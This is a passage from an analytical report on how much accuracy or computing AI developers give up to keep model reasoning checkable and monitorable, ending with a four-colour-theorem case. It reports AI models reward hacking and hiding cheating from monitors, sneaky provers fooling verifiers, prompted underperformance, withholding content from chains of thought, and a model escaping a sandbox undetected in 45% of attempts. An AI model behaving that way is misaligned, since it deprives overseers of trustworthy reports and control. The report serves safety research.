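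Kim and Lee carried out the suggestion in 2026. They first trained a *solver* only to get answers right and then left it unchanged. Next, they trained a *translator* to rewrite the solver's working for a verifier. Because the solver never has to write for a reader, nothing pushes its accuracy down.

The translator also has two roles. The *faithful* translator must keep the solver's final answer and convince the verifier. The *sneaky* translator must convince the verifier of a wrong answer, and the researchers give it the right answer so that it knows what to avoid. Let t be the faithful translator's text and u the sneaky translator's. Let f(t) be 1 if t ends with the solver's answer and 0 if it doesn't. With v, c and r as in the original game, the translator's reward, averaged over all problems, is:

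R_T = ½ [r(v(t), f(t)) + r(v(u), 1 − c(u))]

The only change from the original prover's reward is that f(t) replaces correctness in the first term. The verifier's reward is unchanged. In the version where the verifier moves first, Kim and Lee prove that the players are in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. Like the original theorem, this result assumes that a perfect verifier is available.

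Most of the proof follows the earlier one, but it needs a new case for when the solver is wrong. The faithful translator must then argue for a wrong answer. A sound verifier scores every such argument at 0, so rewording can't help, and changing the answer would make the translator unfaithful to the solver. The translator therefore has no reason to change, and the overseer sees a wrong answer with a score of 0.

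The reward that Kim and Lee used in training treats this case differently. If the solver is wrong, an above-average score counts against the faithful translator, so it has a reason not to make the most persuasive case it can. But a below-average score loses it 2 points. They measure scores in standard deviations from the average of four attempts, and none of four numbers can be 2 standard deviations above their average, so an above-average score always loses the translator less than 2 points. The translator therefore always does better above the average than below it, even when it is defending a wrong answer, and has no incentive to make the solver's mistakes easy to see.

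They tested the method on 1,024 grade-school problems, using a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the solver and translator and a model with 1.5 billion as the verifier. For comparison, they trained a prover in nearly the same way as Kirchner and colleagues did.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
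| Solver's solutions after translation | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The ordinary game cost 34.7 percentage points compared with the solver. Translation cost 0.1, about one problem in the whole test.

### Whether the tax is gone

The translator's score is less impressive than the table suggests, because the translator is given the solver's final answer and told to end with it, which it did 99.8% of the time. The score therefore shows that the translator copies reliably. The method has removed the loss of accuracy only if the translator's solutions are also checkable.

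Kim and Lee offer little evidence on this. They didn't have people judge the solutions, and they don't report how often the verifier accepts wrong ones. About 43% of the translated answers are wrong. If the verifier rejected nearly all of these and accepted most of the correct ones, an overseer would have a useful system without losing accuracy. If it accepted most of the wrong ones, the translator would only have made wrong answers look better. As evidence that the verifier improved, they report that the sneaky translator needed longer to fool it in the second round than in the first.

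The published sample solutions are not reassuring. In one problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the solver must find the total. It calculates 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and gets 168. Before checkability training, the translator's version was wordy but included the addition. After eight rounds, the translator states that the library lent 42 books on the first day and 126 on the second, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator makes the same two statements but answers 126.

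The right and wrong solutions therefore differ only in their last line. To tell them apart, a reader has to work out what the question asks for and do the addition that both leave out. Kim and Lee observe that the later solutions are generally shorter and more structured, but here the translator has cut the one step that a reader needed to see. A verifier that can do the addition itself would not need that step, so training against such a verifier would not discourage the translator from leaving it out.

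It is also unclear whether the verifier was weaker than the solver. Kim and Lee don't show that the verifier couldn't solve the problems itself. It had about a fifth as many parameters as the solver, a much smaller gap than the thousandfold difference in computing between OpenAI's models. When Kim and Lee tried a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters, they saw only limited improvement in legibility.

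The ordinary game may also have done unusually badly in Kim and Lee's version, which achieved about a quarter of the possible gain in accuracy, compared with half for Kirchner and colleagues. Their prover had to write its justification without first working out the answer separately, and Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of the lost accuracy. They also changed several training details and stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. A fairer test would let the ordinary prover work in private before writing for the verifier. If that closed most of the gap, developers wouldn't need a separate translator.

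Even with a perfect translator, every answer would need a second text, which takes more computing time, and the translator and verifier would need several rounds of training. In Leike's terms, the method replaces a performance tax with a development tax and some extra computing. For many uses this would be a good exchange, because a developer can buy more computing but can't always recover lost accuracy.

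### What a translated solution can certify

A translator counts as "faithful" here if it keeps the solver's final answer, even if its text doesn't match the computation behind that answer. The translator is instructed to use the solver's reasoning, but its reward depends only on the answer and the verifier's score, so it can earn full reward by discarding that reasoning and writing a new argument.

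A reader who checks the new argument can confirm the answer but doesn't learn how the solver found it, just as a textbook derivation wouldn't reveal that the solver had memorised the answer. Confirming the answer is enough for a customer who only wants to know whether 168 is right, but not for a developer who is trying to find out whether a model solves problems or exploits leaks in its tests.

The separation does have one advantage for that developer. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's working to please a reader could teach the model to hide its intentions. A translator leaves the solver's working unchanged, so the developer can examine it separately. The developer can then use the translated solution to help judge the answer, and the original working as imperfect evidence of how the solver reached it.

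A study with people gives some support for keeping the two texts separate. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. Some versions learned from DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning, some from summaries or explanations of it, and some from short, correct, program-generated derivations. Raw reasoning gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. A hundred participants then each rated one kind of text. Raw reasoning scored 3.46 out of 5 on whether they could follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.54 for the summaries and 4.84 for the program's derivations.

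The texts people found easiest to follow were thus among the least useful for training. But Bhambri and colleagues asked people how clear the texts seemed, and did not test whether readers could find errors in them. A summary can score well on clarity because it leaves out the step that went wrong, as the library example shows.

### Harder problems

Results on grade-school arithmetic are weak evidence of how much accuracy models lose on difficult tasks when their reasoning must be checkable. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* describes an experiment on logic puzzles, murder mysteries and other multi-step problems. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, which each have about 14 billion parameters. They cut off each model's reasoning after a quarter, a half and three quarters of its length, and gave each excerpt to three other models,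 the *listeners*. The model in training earned a reward each time a listener continued from the excerpt and reached the same answer it had.

This table shows accuracy averaged over four sets of test problems. The last column shows the score out of 100 that a language model gave Qwen3-14B's reasoning for legibility, using Emmons and colleagues' rubric.

| Training | Qwen3-14B accuracy | Phi-4 accuracy | Qwen3-14B legibility |
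|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 51.5% | 93.2 |
| For correctness only | 54.0% | 54.6% | 91.1 |
| For listeners only | 48.1% | 49.3% | 94.7 |
| For both, in one reward | 49.8% | 50.6% | 93.2 |
| For listeners, then for correctness separately | 53.0% | 53.0% | 94.1 |

Combining correctness and agreement with listeners in one reward left both models less accurate than they were before training. The reward for agreement rose, though more slowly than it did alone, while the reward for correctness stayed flat. The researchers did better by training for listeners first, then training a small add-on to the network to give right answers without adjusting the reasoning text. Kim and Lee also separated the two goals, so two quite different experiments suggest that much of the lost accuracy comes from pursuing both at once.

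The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses compared with one trained only to be correct. With the researchers' final method, the tax was 1.0 percentage point for Qwen3-14B and 1.6 for Phi-4. Three of the four test sets have only 120 to 250 problems, so differences this small could be chance. On the largest, with 3,259 logic puzzles, the tax was 2.6 points for Qwen3-14B and 1.7 for Phi-4. The researchers describe the method as improving accuracy, and it does compared with the untrained model.

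An accuracy loss of one to three points is far smaller than 20, but the training achieved something different. The listeners were about as large as the models they listened to, so the reasoning did not have to be clear to a weaker reader. The model was also rewarded when listeners agreed with its answer, whether or not the answer was right, so a model that led every listener to the same mistake would have done well. The experiment had no sneaky role, and nobody tested whether a verifier or a person could reject wrong solutions. It shows that reasoning on harder problems can be made clearer with little loss of accuracy, but not how much accuracy a model must give up for soundness.

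### The cost of keeping to one language

A simpler requirement is that a model reason in one language. After R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency when it trained R1. The reward is the fraction of words in the chain of thought that are in the intended language. If the intended language is English and 150 of 200 words are in English, the model gets 0.75, which the training program adds to its other rewards.

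To measure how this reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model kept to one language throughout training with the reward, but mixed languages more and more without it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that performance with the reward was comparable in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

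*Think Natively* (2025) reports that, as with DeepSeek's model, requiring consistent language lowered accuracy. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model was meant to reason in the language of the question. When the researchers removed the reward for language consistency, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English.

DeepSeek's model lost little accuracy, perhaps because the requirement is so modest. Counting words can't show whether a sentence makes sense, whether a step is missing or whether the conclusion follows, so a model could receive the full reward for fluent but meaningless English. The reward removes a language barrier for a reader who knows only English, but it doesn't ensure that the reader can check the reasoning.

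Some researchers think such losses are unavoidable. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study training that rewards only final answers. They define *language drift* as the distance between a model's probabilities of producing particular reasoning and answers and people's probabilities of producing them. They prove that for any limit on drift, a looser limit would allow a higher maximum reward. They conclude that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance on the most advanced tasks, and suggest that their theorem may explain DeepSeek's result.

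The theorem is weaker than this conclusion because Sullivan and Koller's definition of drift includes the answers, so a model can drift simply by making fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose a question is so simple that nobody writes any working, and people give the right answer 90% of the time and one particular wrong answer 10% of the time. A model that is right 99% of the time then has a drift of 0.14, and one that is right 99.99% of the time has a drift of 0.60. Drift grows without limit as the model approaches perfect accuracy, even though there is no reasoning text to become less readable.

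Sullivan and Koller recognise that drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still matters on problems people usually get wrong. If a model reasons as people do on such a problem but reaches the right answer, they argue, its words must no longer mean what people mean by them. That is a fair point about a model that copies people's mistaken reasoning. But it doesn't rule out a model that writes a correct argument people could follow but would rarely have thought of, which is what an overseer wants from a prover. They also say they have not established how steeply reward falls as the limit on drift tightens, and the fall could range from negligible to severe depending on the task.

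In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, reasoning drifted further from ordinary language when a model had to learn something new than when training only brought out abilities it already had. If this holds for larger models, requiring readable reasoning would reduce accuracy most on the problems where developers are trying to extend what models can do. They also found that models trained separately from the same starting model on the same problems developed different unusual ways of writing. A second model with the same training might therefore be unable to follow the first one's reasoning.

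## Measurements on existing models: accuracy, readability and computing cost

If accuracy and readability conflict, the most accurate existing models should write the reasoning that is hardest to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tested this on 12 models, all much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. It used models that anyone can download, because companies that sell access to a model usually show customers only a summary of its reasoning. The 12 models wrote 84,396 chains of thought for 7,033 problems: 5,000 from mathematics competitions, 448 from graduate-level science and 1,585 logic questions from the American law school admission test.

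### Helping a weaker model finish

The researchers measured how much each chain of thought helped a weaker model. They cut each chain off at many points, gave the weaker model everything before the cut, and let it finish the problem. *Transfer utility* is the share of these attempts that end in the right answer.

Suppose a strong model solves a problem in ten steps, and a weaker model makes five attempts to finish the solution, given the first two, four, six, eight and then all ten steps. If the weaker model succeeds only when given six or more steps, it is right in three of the five attempts, so the transfer utility is 60%. If the strong model had skipped the middle of the argument, the weaker model might succeed only after reading the last step, and the transfer utility would be 20%.

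The weaker models had about 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. In this table, rank 1 for transfer utility means the most helpful reasoning, and rank 1 for brevity means the shortest.

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer utility rank | Brevity rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
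| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranks 11th for transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, joint third for accuracy, ranks first for transfer utility, and the model ranked last has middling accuracy. The researchers report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, where −1 would mean that transfer utility always fell as accuracy rose and 0 would mean no relationship.

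Even this modest correlation of −0.39 is uncertain. Its published margin of error, −0.42 to −0.36, is far too narrow for a sample of only 12 models. The figure appears to come from treating each model's results on each of the three problem sets as a separate point. The overall ranks in the table give a correlation of only about −0.17, which chance alone would often produce with 12 models.

Comparing models from the same family gives slightly more support for a trade-off. In the GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 pairs, the more accurate model ranks one or two places lower for transfer utility. DeepSeek-R1 is an exception because it is slightly more accurate than its smaller "distilled" version and also ranks seven places higher. The evidence suggests a weak tendency for more accurate models to be harder to follow, but the exceptions show that a developer can sometimes get both accuracy and readability.

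Transfer utility is much more closely related to length. The four models with the highest transfer utility also write the most. OpenReasoning-32B averages 5,716 *tokens* (the words and word fragments that models read and write) per problem, while Gemma-3-12B averages 686. A model that writes out more steps leaves fewer gaps for a weaker reader to fill, but every token takes computing to produce. Length doesn't explain why more accurate models tend to have lower transfer utility, because the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is −0.37 after controlling for length, almost the same as without that adjustment.

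A model could also score well by stating the answer early. To test for this, the researchers recalculated the ranks using only excerpts that stopped before the answer first appeared. The new ranks were much the same as the original ones, with an average correlation of 0.84.

### Finding mistakes

Transfer utility covers only the 1,761 of 7,033 problems (about a quarter) that all 12 large models solved. It therefore leaves out the hard problems and wrong answers for which an overseer most needs help.

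The researchers therefore ran a second test, in which a weak model read complete solutions and flagged those it judged wrong. They scored this checker by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if the checker flags most of the wrong solutions and is usually right when it flags one. On the mathematics problems, the models with higher transfer utility were generally easier to check. When the wrong solutions were the models' own mistakes, the checker scored 0.85 on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, 0.80 on Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. It scored 0.63 on solutions from GPT-OSS-20B, which is less accurate than GPT-OSS-120B. These mistakes came from problems that most of the models failed, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the gap.

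The advantage disappeared on graduate-level science, where transfer utility no longer predicted how well the checker did once the researchers controlled for length. A reader can recheck a line of algebra from the text alone, but checking a claim about how a protein behaves requires knowledge that the small checker lacked. Writing out more steps can't supply this knowledge unless the reader can confirm the facts in them. Readable reasoning is therefore likely to be worth more in mathematics and logic than in fields where most errors are factual.

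### Human readers

The reasoning that helps a weak model may be quite different from what people need. DeepSeek-R1 ranks third for transfer utility, but participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study found its raw reasoning much harder to follow than summaries or program-written derivations. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but length could explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought are about 4,000 tokens long, or 3,000 words. A small model can read this in seconds and use whatever helps, while a person needs more than ten minutes and has to keep track of every false start.

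Settling whether a text is checkable takes a test like Kirchner and colleagues', which counted people's errors in judging solutions. People's ratings of clarity are not enough, and neither is a weak model's success in continuing the text. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* collected no such human judgements, and it recommends studying how its measures relate to real readers' experience.

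### The monitorability tax

If readable reasoning is longer, a developer can try to buy it with computing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examined this exchange using 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. They cover three kinds of question that a monitor might have to answer about a model:

- **Why its behaviour changed.** Experimenters add something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor must detect its influence.
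- **How it solved the task.** Experts list the few theorems that could solve a mathematics problem, and the monitor must identify which ones the model used.
- **Whether its output has a certain property.** In a coding task where the testers can reliably detect cheating, the monitor must predict whether the model cheated.

In its simplest form, the score is the share of cases with the property that the monitor correctly flags, multiplied by the share of cases without the property that it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and doesn't flag 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin flip scores 0.25.

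In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Larger models might be harder to monitor, because they do more computing per token and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

To measure the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models, varying the computing used in their initial training by a factor of 100. It then gave them all the same further training on mathematics, science and coding problems, and tested each at several levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model writes before it answers. A smaller model at higher effort was usually nearly as capable as a larger one at low effort and easier to monitor, but it needed more computing to run. OpenAI calls this extra computing the *monitorability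 tax*.

Computing per token grows roughly in proportion to a model's number of parameters. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters answers a question in 1,000 tokens, and one with 10 billion needs 15,000 tokens to do about as well. Each of the smaller model's tokens takes a tenth of the computing, so its answer uses 1.5 times as much in total, a tax of 50%. The customer may also wait longer. If the smaller model writes tokens five times as fast, its answer still takes three times as long. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison.

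The developer could instead use the extra computing for more reasoning by the large model, which would give slightly more capability but much less monitorability. Choosing the smaller model therefore takes extra computing and gives up the capability that the same computing would have added to the large model.

The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained only one model of each size, and the medium-sized model's result did not fit with the others, perhaps because of chance in its training. The capability tests also used science, mathematics and coding problems similar to those in the training, so if small models cope less well with unfamiliar tasks, the tax will be higher in ordinary use than in the experiment.

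### Asking further questions

A developer can improve monitoring without making the model reason longer on every answer. OpenAI also tried asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether a hint had influenced its choice, while leaving its earlier reasoning in view. The monitor then read both chains of thought. This helped most when the model had originally reasoned only briefly, and repeating the question helped further.

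If a developer asks the model a follow-up question about 2% of its answers, and each question takes as much computing as one extra answer, the formula for best-of-*n* gives a tax of only 2%. But the developer has to know which answers to ask about. If the monitor misses a problem on its first reading, the developer has no reason to ask about that answer, although random questioning would catch some of these cases. OpenAI describes the results as preliminary. The benefit came mainly from the new reasoning the model produced when it answered the follow-up question. The monitor gained less from reading the answer alone, so a developer can't rely only on the model's account of what it did.

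The monitor also takes computing power to run. Larger monitors generally did better, as did monitors that reasoned for longer, and performance improved faster with extra computing when the monitors could read the chain of thought. A developer with a fixed computing budget therefore has to divide it between the model's reasoning and the monitor.

### How training changes the price

The monitorability tax is defined for a fixed set of models, but training can make a model easier or harder to monitor. OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its large training runs and found little overall change, apart from an improvement early on.

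One evaluation prompted the model to underperform deliberately and checked whether a monitor noticed. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced an apparent decline in the monitor's score late in training to a statistical error. They had run the model 30 times on each problem with the prompt and 30 times without it, and kept the problems on which it did worse with the prompt. Late in training the prompt had almost stopped working, so most of the remaining differences were due to chance, and the analysis penalised the monitor for missing deliberate underperformance that had not happened. The corrected method uses 60% of the runs to choose the problems and the rest to score the monitor. It finds too few real cases to give any score after about step 600.

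Three studies examine in more detail how training affects monitorability. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked it in models rewarded only for correct answers and correct formatting. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, gave models rewards that conflicted with their instructions. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models directly for informative reasoning. The studies used different models and measures, so their effect sizes cannot be compared.

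| Study | What training rewarded | Monitorability | Capability and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Correct answers and formatting | Usually rose early, then levelled off or fell | Capability rose in most runs, but not when training used only instruction-following tasks |
| Yan and Hewitt | Behaviour that broke the instructions | Monitor flagged 18% of the cheating | Code that passed only some of its tests rose from about 14% to 62% of solutions |
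| Anwar and colleagues, shortened reasoning | Informative reasoning | Regained 56% of what shortening had cost on science questions | Kept 80% of the saving in length; accuracy held or rose on two other tests |
| Anwar and colleagues, coding | Informative reasoning | Share of cheating that the monitor flagged rose from 1% to 37% | Correct solutions rose from 11% to 49%; reasoning became 4.5 times as long |

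### Gains that nobody asked for

Xiong and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, coding, science or instruction-following tasks, or on mixtures of these. The monitorability score rose in the first 300 steps, least with science (0.06) and most with instruction following (0.17). Over the next 500 steps, it rose by another 0.09 with the full mixture, but did not rise with science and fell slightly with mathematics.

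Instruction-following tasks, which require a model to satisfy explicit constraints, seem especially useful for monitorability. When Xiong and colleagues added a final stage of these tasks after other training, the larger model's best score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller one's from 0.42 to 0.57. Training on these tasks alone made the smaller model easier to monitor but considerably less capable.

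Some of the gain may come from the way the researchers measured it. Most of their tests place a hint in the question and check whether a monitor can detect its influence. As scores rose, the models attended more to the question when writing both their reasoning and their answers, but they did not attend more to the reasoning when writing their answers. A model might therefore mention hints more often without relying more on its written reasoning. The researchers also altered the end of a chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed to match. The results mostly agreed with the original scores for the larger model, but less consistently for the smaller one.

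When Xiong and colleagues let the smaller model write up to 8,192 tokens instead of 4,096 during mathematics training, it became slightly more capable, but its monitorability score fell from 0.36 to 0.29. They suggest that the longer limit encouraged rambling. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, because OpenAI asked an already trained model to reason for longer. A developer might do best to keep reasoning fairly short in training and allow more of it in use, but neither study tested that combination.

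### Rewards that conflict with the instructions

Yan and Hewitt studied what happens when a developer rewards the wrong thing, which is hard to avoid on complex tasks. In one experiment, they told models to stay within a word limit but rewarded them only for exceeding it. The models learned to write answers up to three times too long, while still reasoning about how to stay within the limit. In a coding experiment, they rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others. Across all the tasks, models trained this way broke their instructions 87% of the time, compared with 5% for models trained with a correct reward.

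Here the developer gains nothing from the poor monitorability. The flawed reward makes the model's work worse and prevents the monitor from explaining why. Correcting the reward would improve both the work and the monitoring, but the developer may not know that the reward is flawed.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to show a language model examples of outputs and the rewards they earned, and have it describe what the reward seems to favour. They then include this description in the training prompts. The models began to state openly in their reasoning what they were being rewarded for, and monitorability scores rose by an average of 0.24 or 0.42, depending on the scoring method. The remedy makes the cheating visible but doesn't stop it, because the flawed reward stays in place until the developer notices the problem and corrects the reward.

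### Rewarding informative reasoning

Rewarding a model when a monitor approves of its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, because the reward is for looking acceptable. To improve monitorability while avoiding this problem, Anwar and colleagues train without a monitor and reward a chain of thought for how much it helps to predict the model's own output.

For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. Let p(o | z) be the probability that the model would produce output o after reasoning z, and let p̄(o) be the average of this probability over all the chains of thought for that question. If the output is L tokens long, the reward is:

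r = [log p(o | z) − log p̄(o)] / L

Suppose there are two chains of thought and the output is a single token. If the model would give that output with probability 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the output is equally likely after either one, the reward is zero, because reading the reasoning doesn't help the monitor predict what the model will do.

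This reward alone would not ensure that people could understand the reasoning, since a chain of thought written in a private code could still predict the output perfectly. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought, which discourages it from giving words new meanings. They also concentrate the reward on the least informative chains of thought, so that the model can't raise its average by improving those that are already clear.

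In one experiment, researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its reasoning. On difficult science questions, its average length fell from about 71 sentences to 24. Its monitorability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4 based on Emmons and colleagues' ratings for coverage and legibility. Training for informative reasoning then recovered just over half of the lost monitorability and raised the average length to about 35 sentences, about 44% longer than the shortened version but half as long as the original.

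Much of this benefit could come from the extra length, since a simpler reward for writing more tokens gave competitive results in this experiment. In the coding experiment, however, the monitor detected only 4% of the cheating when length was rewarded, compared with 37% under the new method at almost the same length. Without the penalty on changed meanings, the monitor flagged 55% of the cheating, but its false alarms rose from 4% to 20% of honest solutions, and the model solved far fewer problems correctly.

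In the coding result, the model became both easier to monitor and better at its task, which looks like a negative tax. But the researchers started with a model that earlier training had taught to cheat and hide it, so it had a lot of lost performance to recover. Even afterwards, the monitor missed almost two-thirds of the remaining cheating.

The method also worked on a model that nobody had deliberately made worse. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on harmful requests and had monitors predict from part of its reasoning whether it would give an unsafe answer. On one set of requests, a monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 64% to 75%, although the reasoning became shorter. On other tasks the reasoning grew by more than half, so the amount of computing needed varies. Anwar and colleagues say further work must test whether the gains survive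 continued training and deliberate attempts at evasion.

### Models that can solve problems without writing

All these methods are most useful when a model needs to write in order to think, and the newest models need to do so less. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from pre-release tests of models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some are weakening faster than they expected.

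One test measured the hardest mathematics problems a model could solve without writing out its steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The models AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes or less. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

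Shorter reasoning does not fully explain why Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra scored significantly lower on monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor could see everything.

This means developers have to give up more for monitorable reasoning. They get less from the same spending on written reasoning, and part of what they give up is now capability instead of computing. Suppose a task is about as hard as a competition problem that takes a student 30 minutes. The models that AISI tested before Astra would have had to write out steps to solve it, so a developer could expect the text to contain at least some of the reasoning that led to the answer. Astra may be able to do the same task without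 writing anything, and asking it to show its working doesn't guarantee that it depends on what it writes. A developer who wants a model that needs to write would have to use a weaker one and give up whatever Astra does better. Paying for more computing wouldn't recover that capability.

How often this ability matters depends on how models use it. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which Astra was instructed to evade monitoring, and OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The company has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Anwar and colleagues similarly report that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can withhold information when instructed to. OpenAI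 cautions in Astra's system card that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

Long reasoning still seems to offer some protection. AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their chains of thought. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but, as 凤凰网科技 reports, still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Longer reasoning may therefore remain worth the extra computation on difficult tasks, even as it loses its value on easier ones. The boundary between the two has moved from 6 minutes to 40 on AISI's scale.

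Developers could instead rely on monitors that look only at what a model does, but these are also becoming less effective. AISI asked models to try to escape a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the model's frequent refusals to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

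Keeping reasoning readable could mean giving up much more capability if developers adopt designs that reason entirely in internal states, with no text. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, found disagreement about whether such designs will replace today's. If they prove more capable, a developer who insists on readable reasoning will have to give up all of that advantage.

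Answers are no harder to confirm when a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, because it can still produce a proof or derivation afterwards. The amount of capability given up has risen mainly for overseers who need to know what a model is doing.

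## A case from mathematics: the four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is the statement that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries never share a colour. Each country must be in one piece, and two countries count as neighbours only if they share a stretch of border, not just a corner. Francis Guthrie conjectured it in 1852 after noticing that four colours were enough for the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976, using a computer for a part that no person could repeat by hand. According to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*, it was the first major theorem proved using a computer.

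### From all maps to a finite list

There are infinitely many possible maps, so nobody can check them one by one. Appel and Haken instead supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered one with the fewest countries, so that four colours are enough for any smaller map. They used a list of *configurations* to show that this map can't exist. A configuration is a small group of adjoining countries, each with a specified number of neighbours.

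The list had to be *unavoidable*, meaning that every map contains at least one configuration from the list. Each configuration also had to be *reducible*, meaning that the smallest five-colour map can't contain it. If a list meets both conditions, the smallest five-colour map must contain one of the configurations but can't contain any of them, so no such map exists.

A single country with three neighbours is a simple reducible configuration. Suppose the smallest map that needs five colours contains one. Erasing one of the country's borders merges it with a neighbour. The new map has one country fewer, so four colours are enough for it. When the border is put back, the country's three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves a fourth for the country. Four colours are therefore enough for the original map, which contradicts the assumption.

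Maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner, the only maps the proof needs, give a small example of an unavoidable list. The surrounding sea counts as a country. If such a map has N corners, E borders and F countries, Euler's formula gives N − E + F = 2. Three borders meet at every corner and every border has two ends, so 3N = 2E. Together, these equations give an average of 2E/F = 6 − 12/F borders per country. This is less than six, so at least one country has five neighbours or fewer. Single countries with two, three, four and five neighbours therefore form an unavoidable list.

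### A short proof with a mistake in it

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that used this list of four. He had to show that each item was reducible. Countries with two or three neighbours are easy, and for four neighbours he invented a method that all later correct proofs have used.

Set the country aside, colour the rest of the map, and suppose that its neighbours, in order, are red, green, blue and yellow. Start at the red neighbour and follow every connected red or blue country. If this *chain* doesn't reach the blue neighbour, swap red and blue in it. The red neighbour turns blue, and red is free for the country in the middle. If the chain does reach the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. A chain of green and yellow countries that starts at the green neighbour then can't reach the yellow one, so swapping its colours frees green.

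When there are five neighbours, two may share a colour, and Kempe swapped two chains to free that colour. Either swap works alone. But Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof* that swapping one chain can change another, so the first swap may break the barrier that made the second one safe.

Percy Heawood found this mistake in 1890, after mathematicians had accepted the proof for eleven years, though any of them could read it from beginning to end. They also accepted a different proof, which Peter Tait published in 1880, until Julius Petersen pointed out a gap in 1891. In this report's terms, expert human verifiers falsely accepted two proofs, although nobody wrote either one to deceive them. Being able to follow a proof doesn't guarantee that a reader will notice its errors.

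### What people checked and what the computer checked

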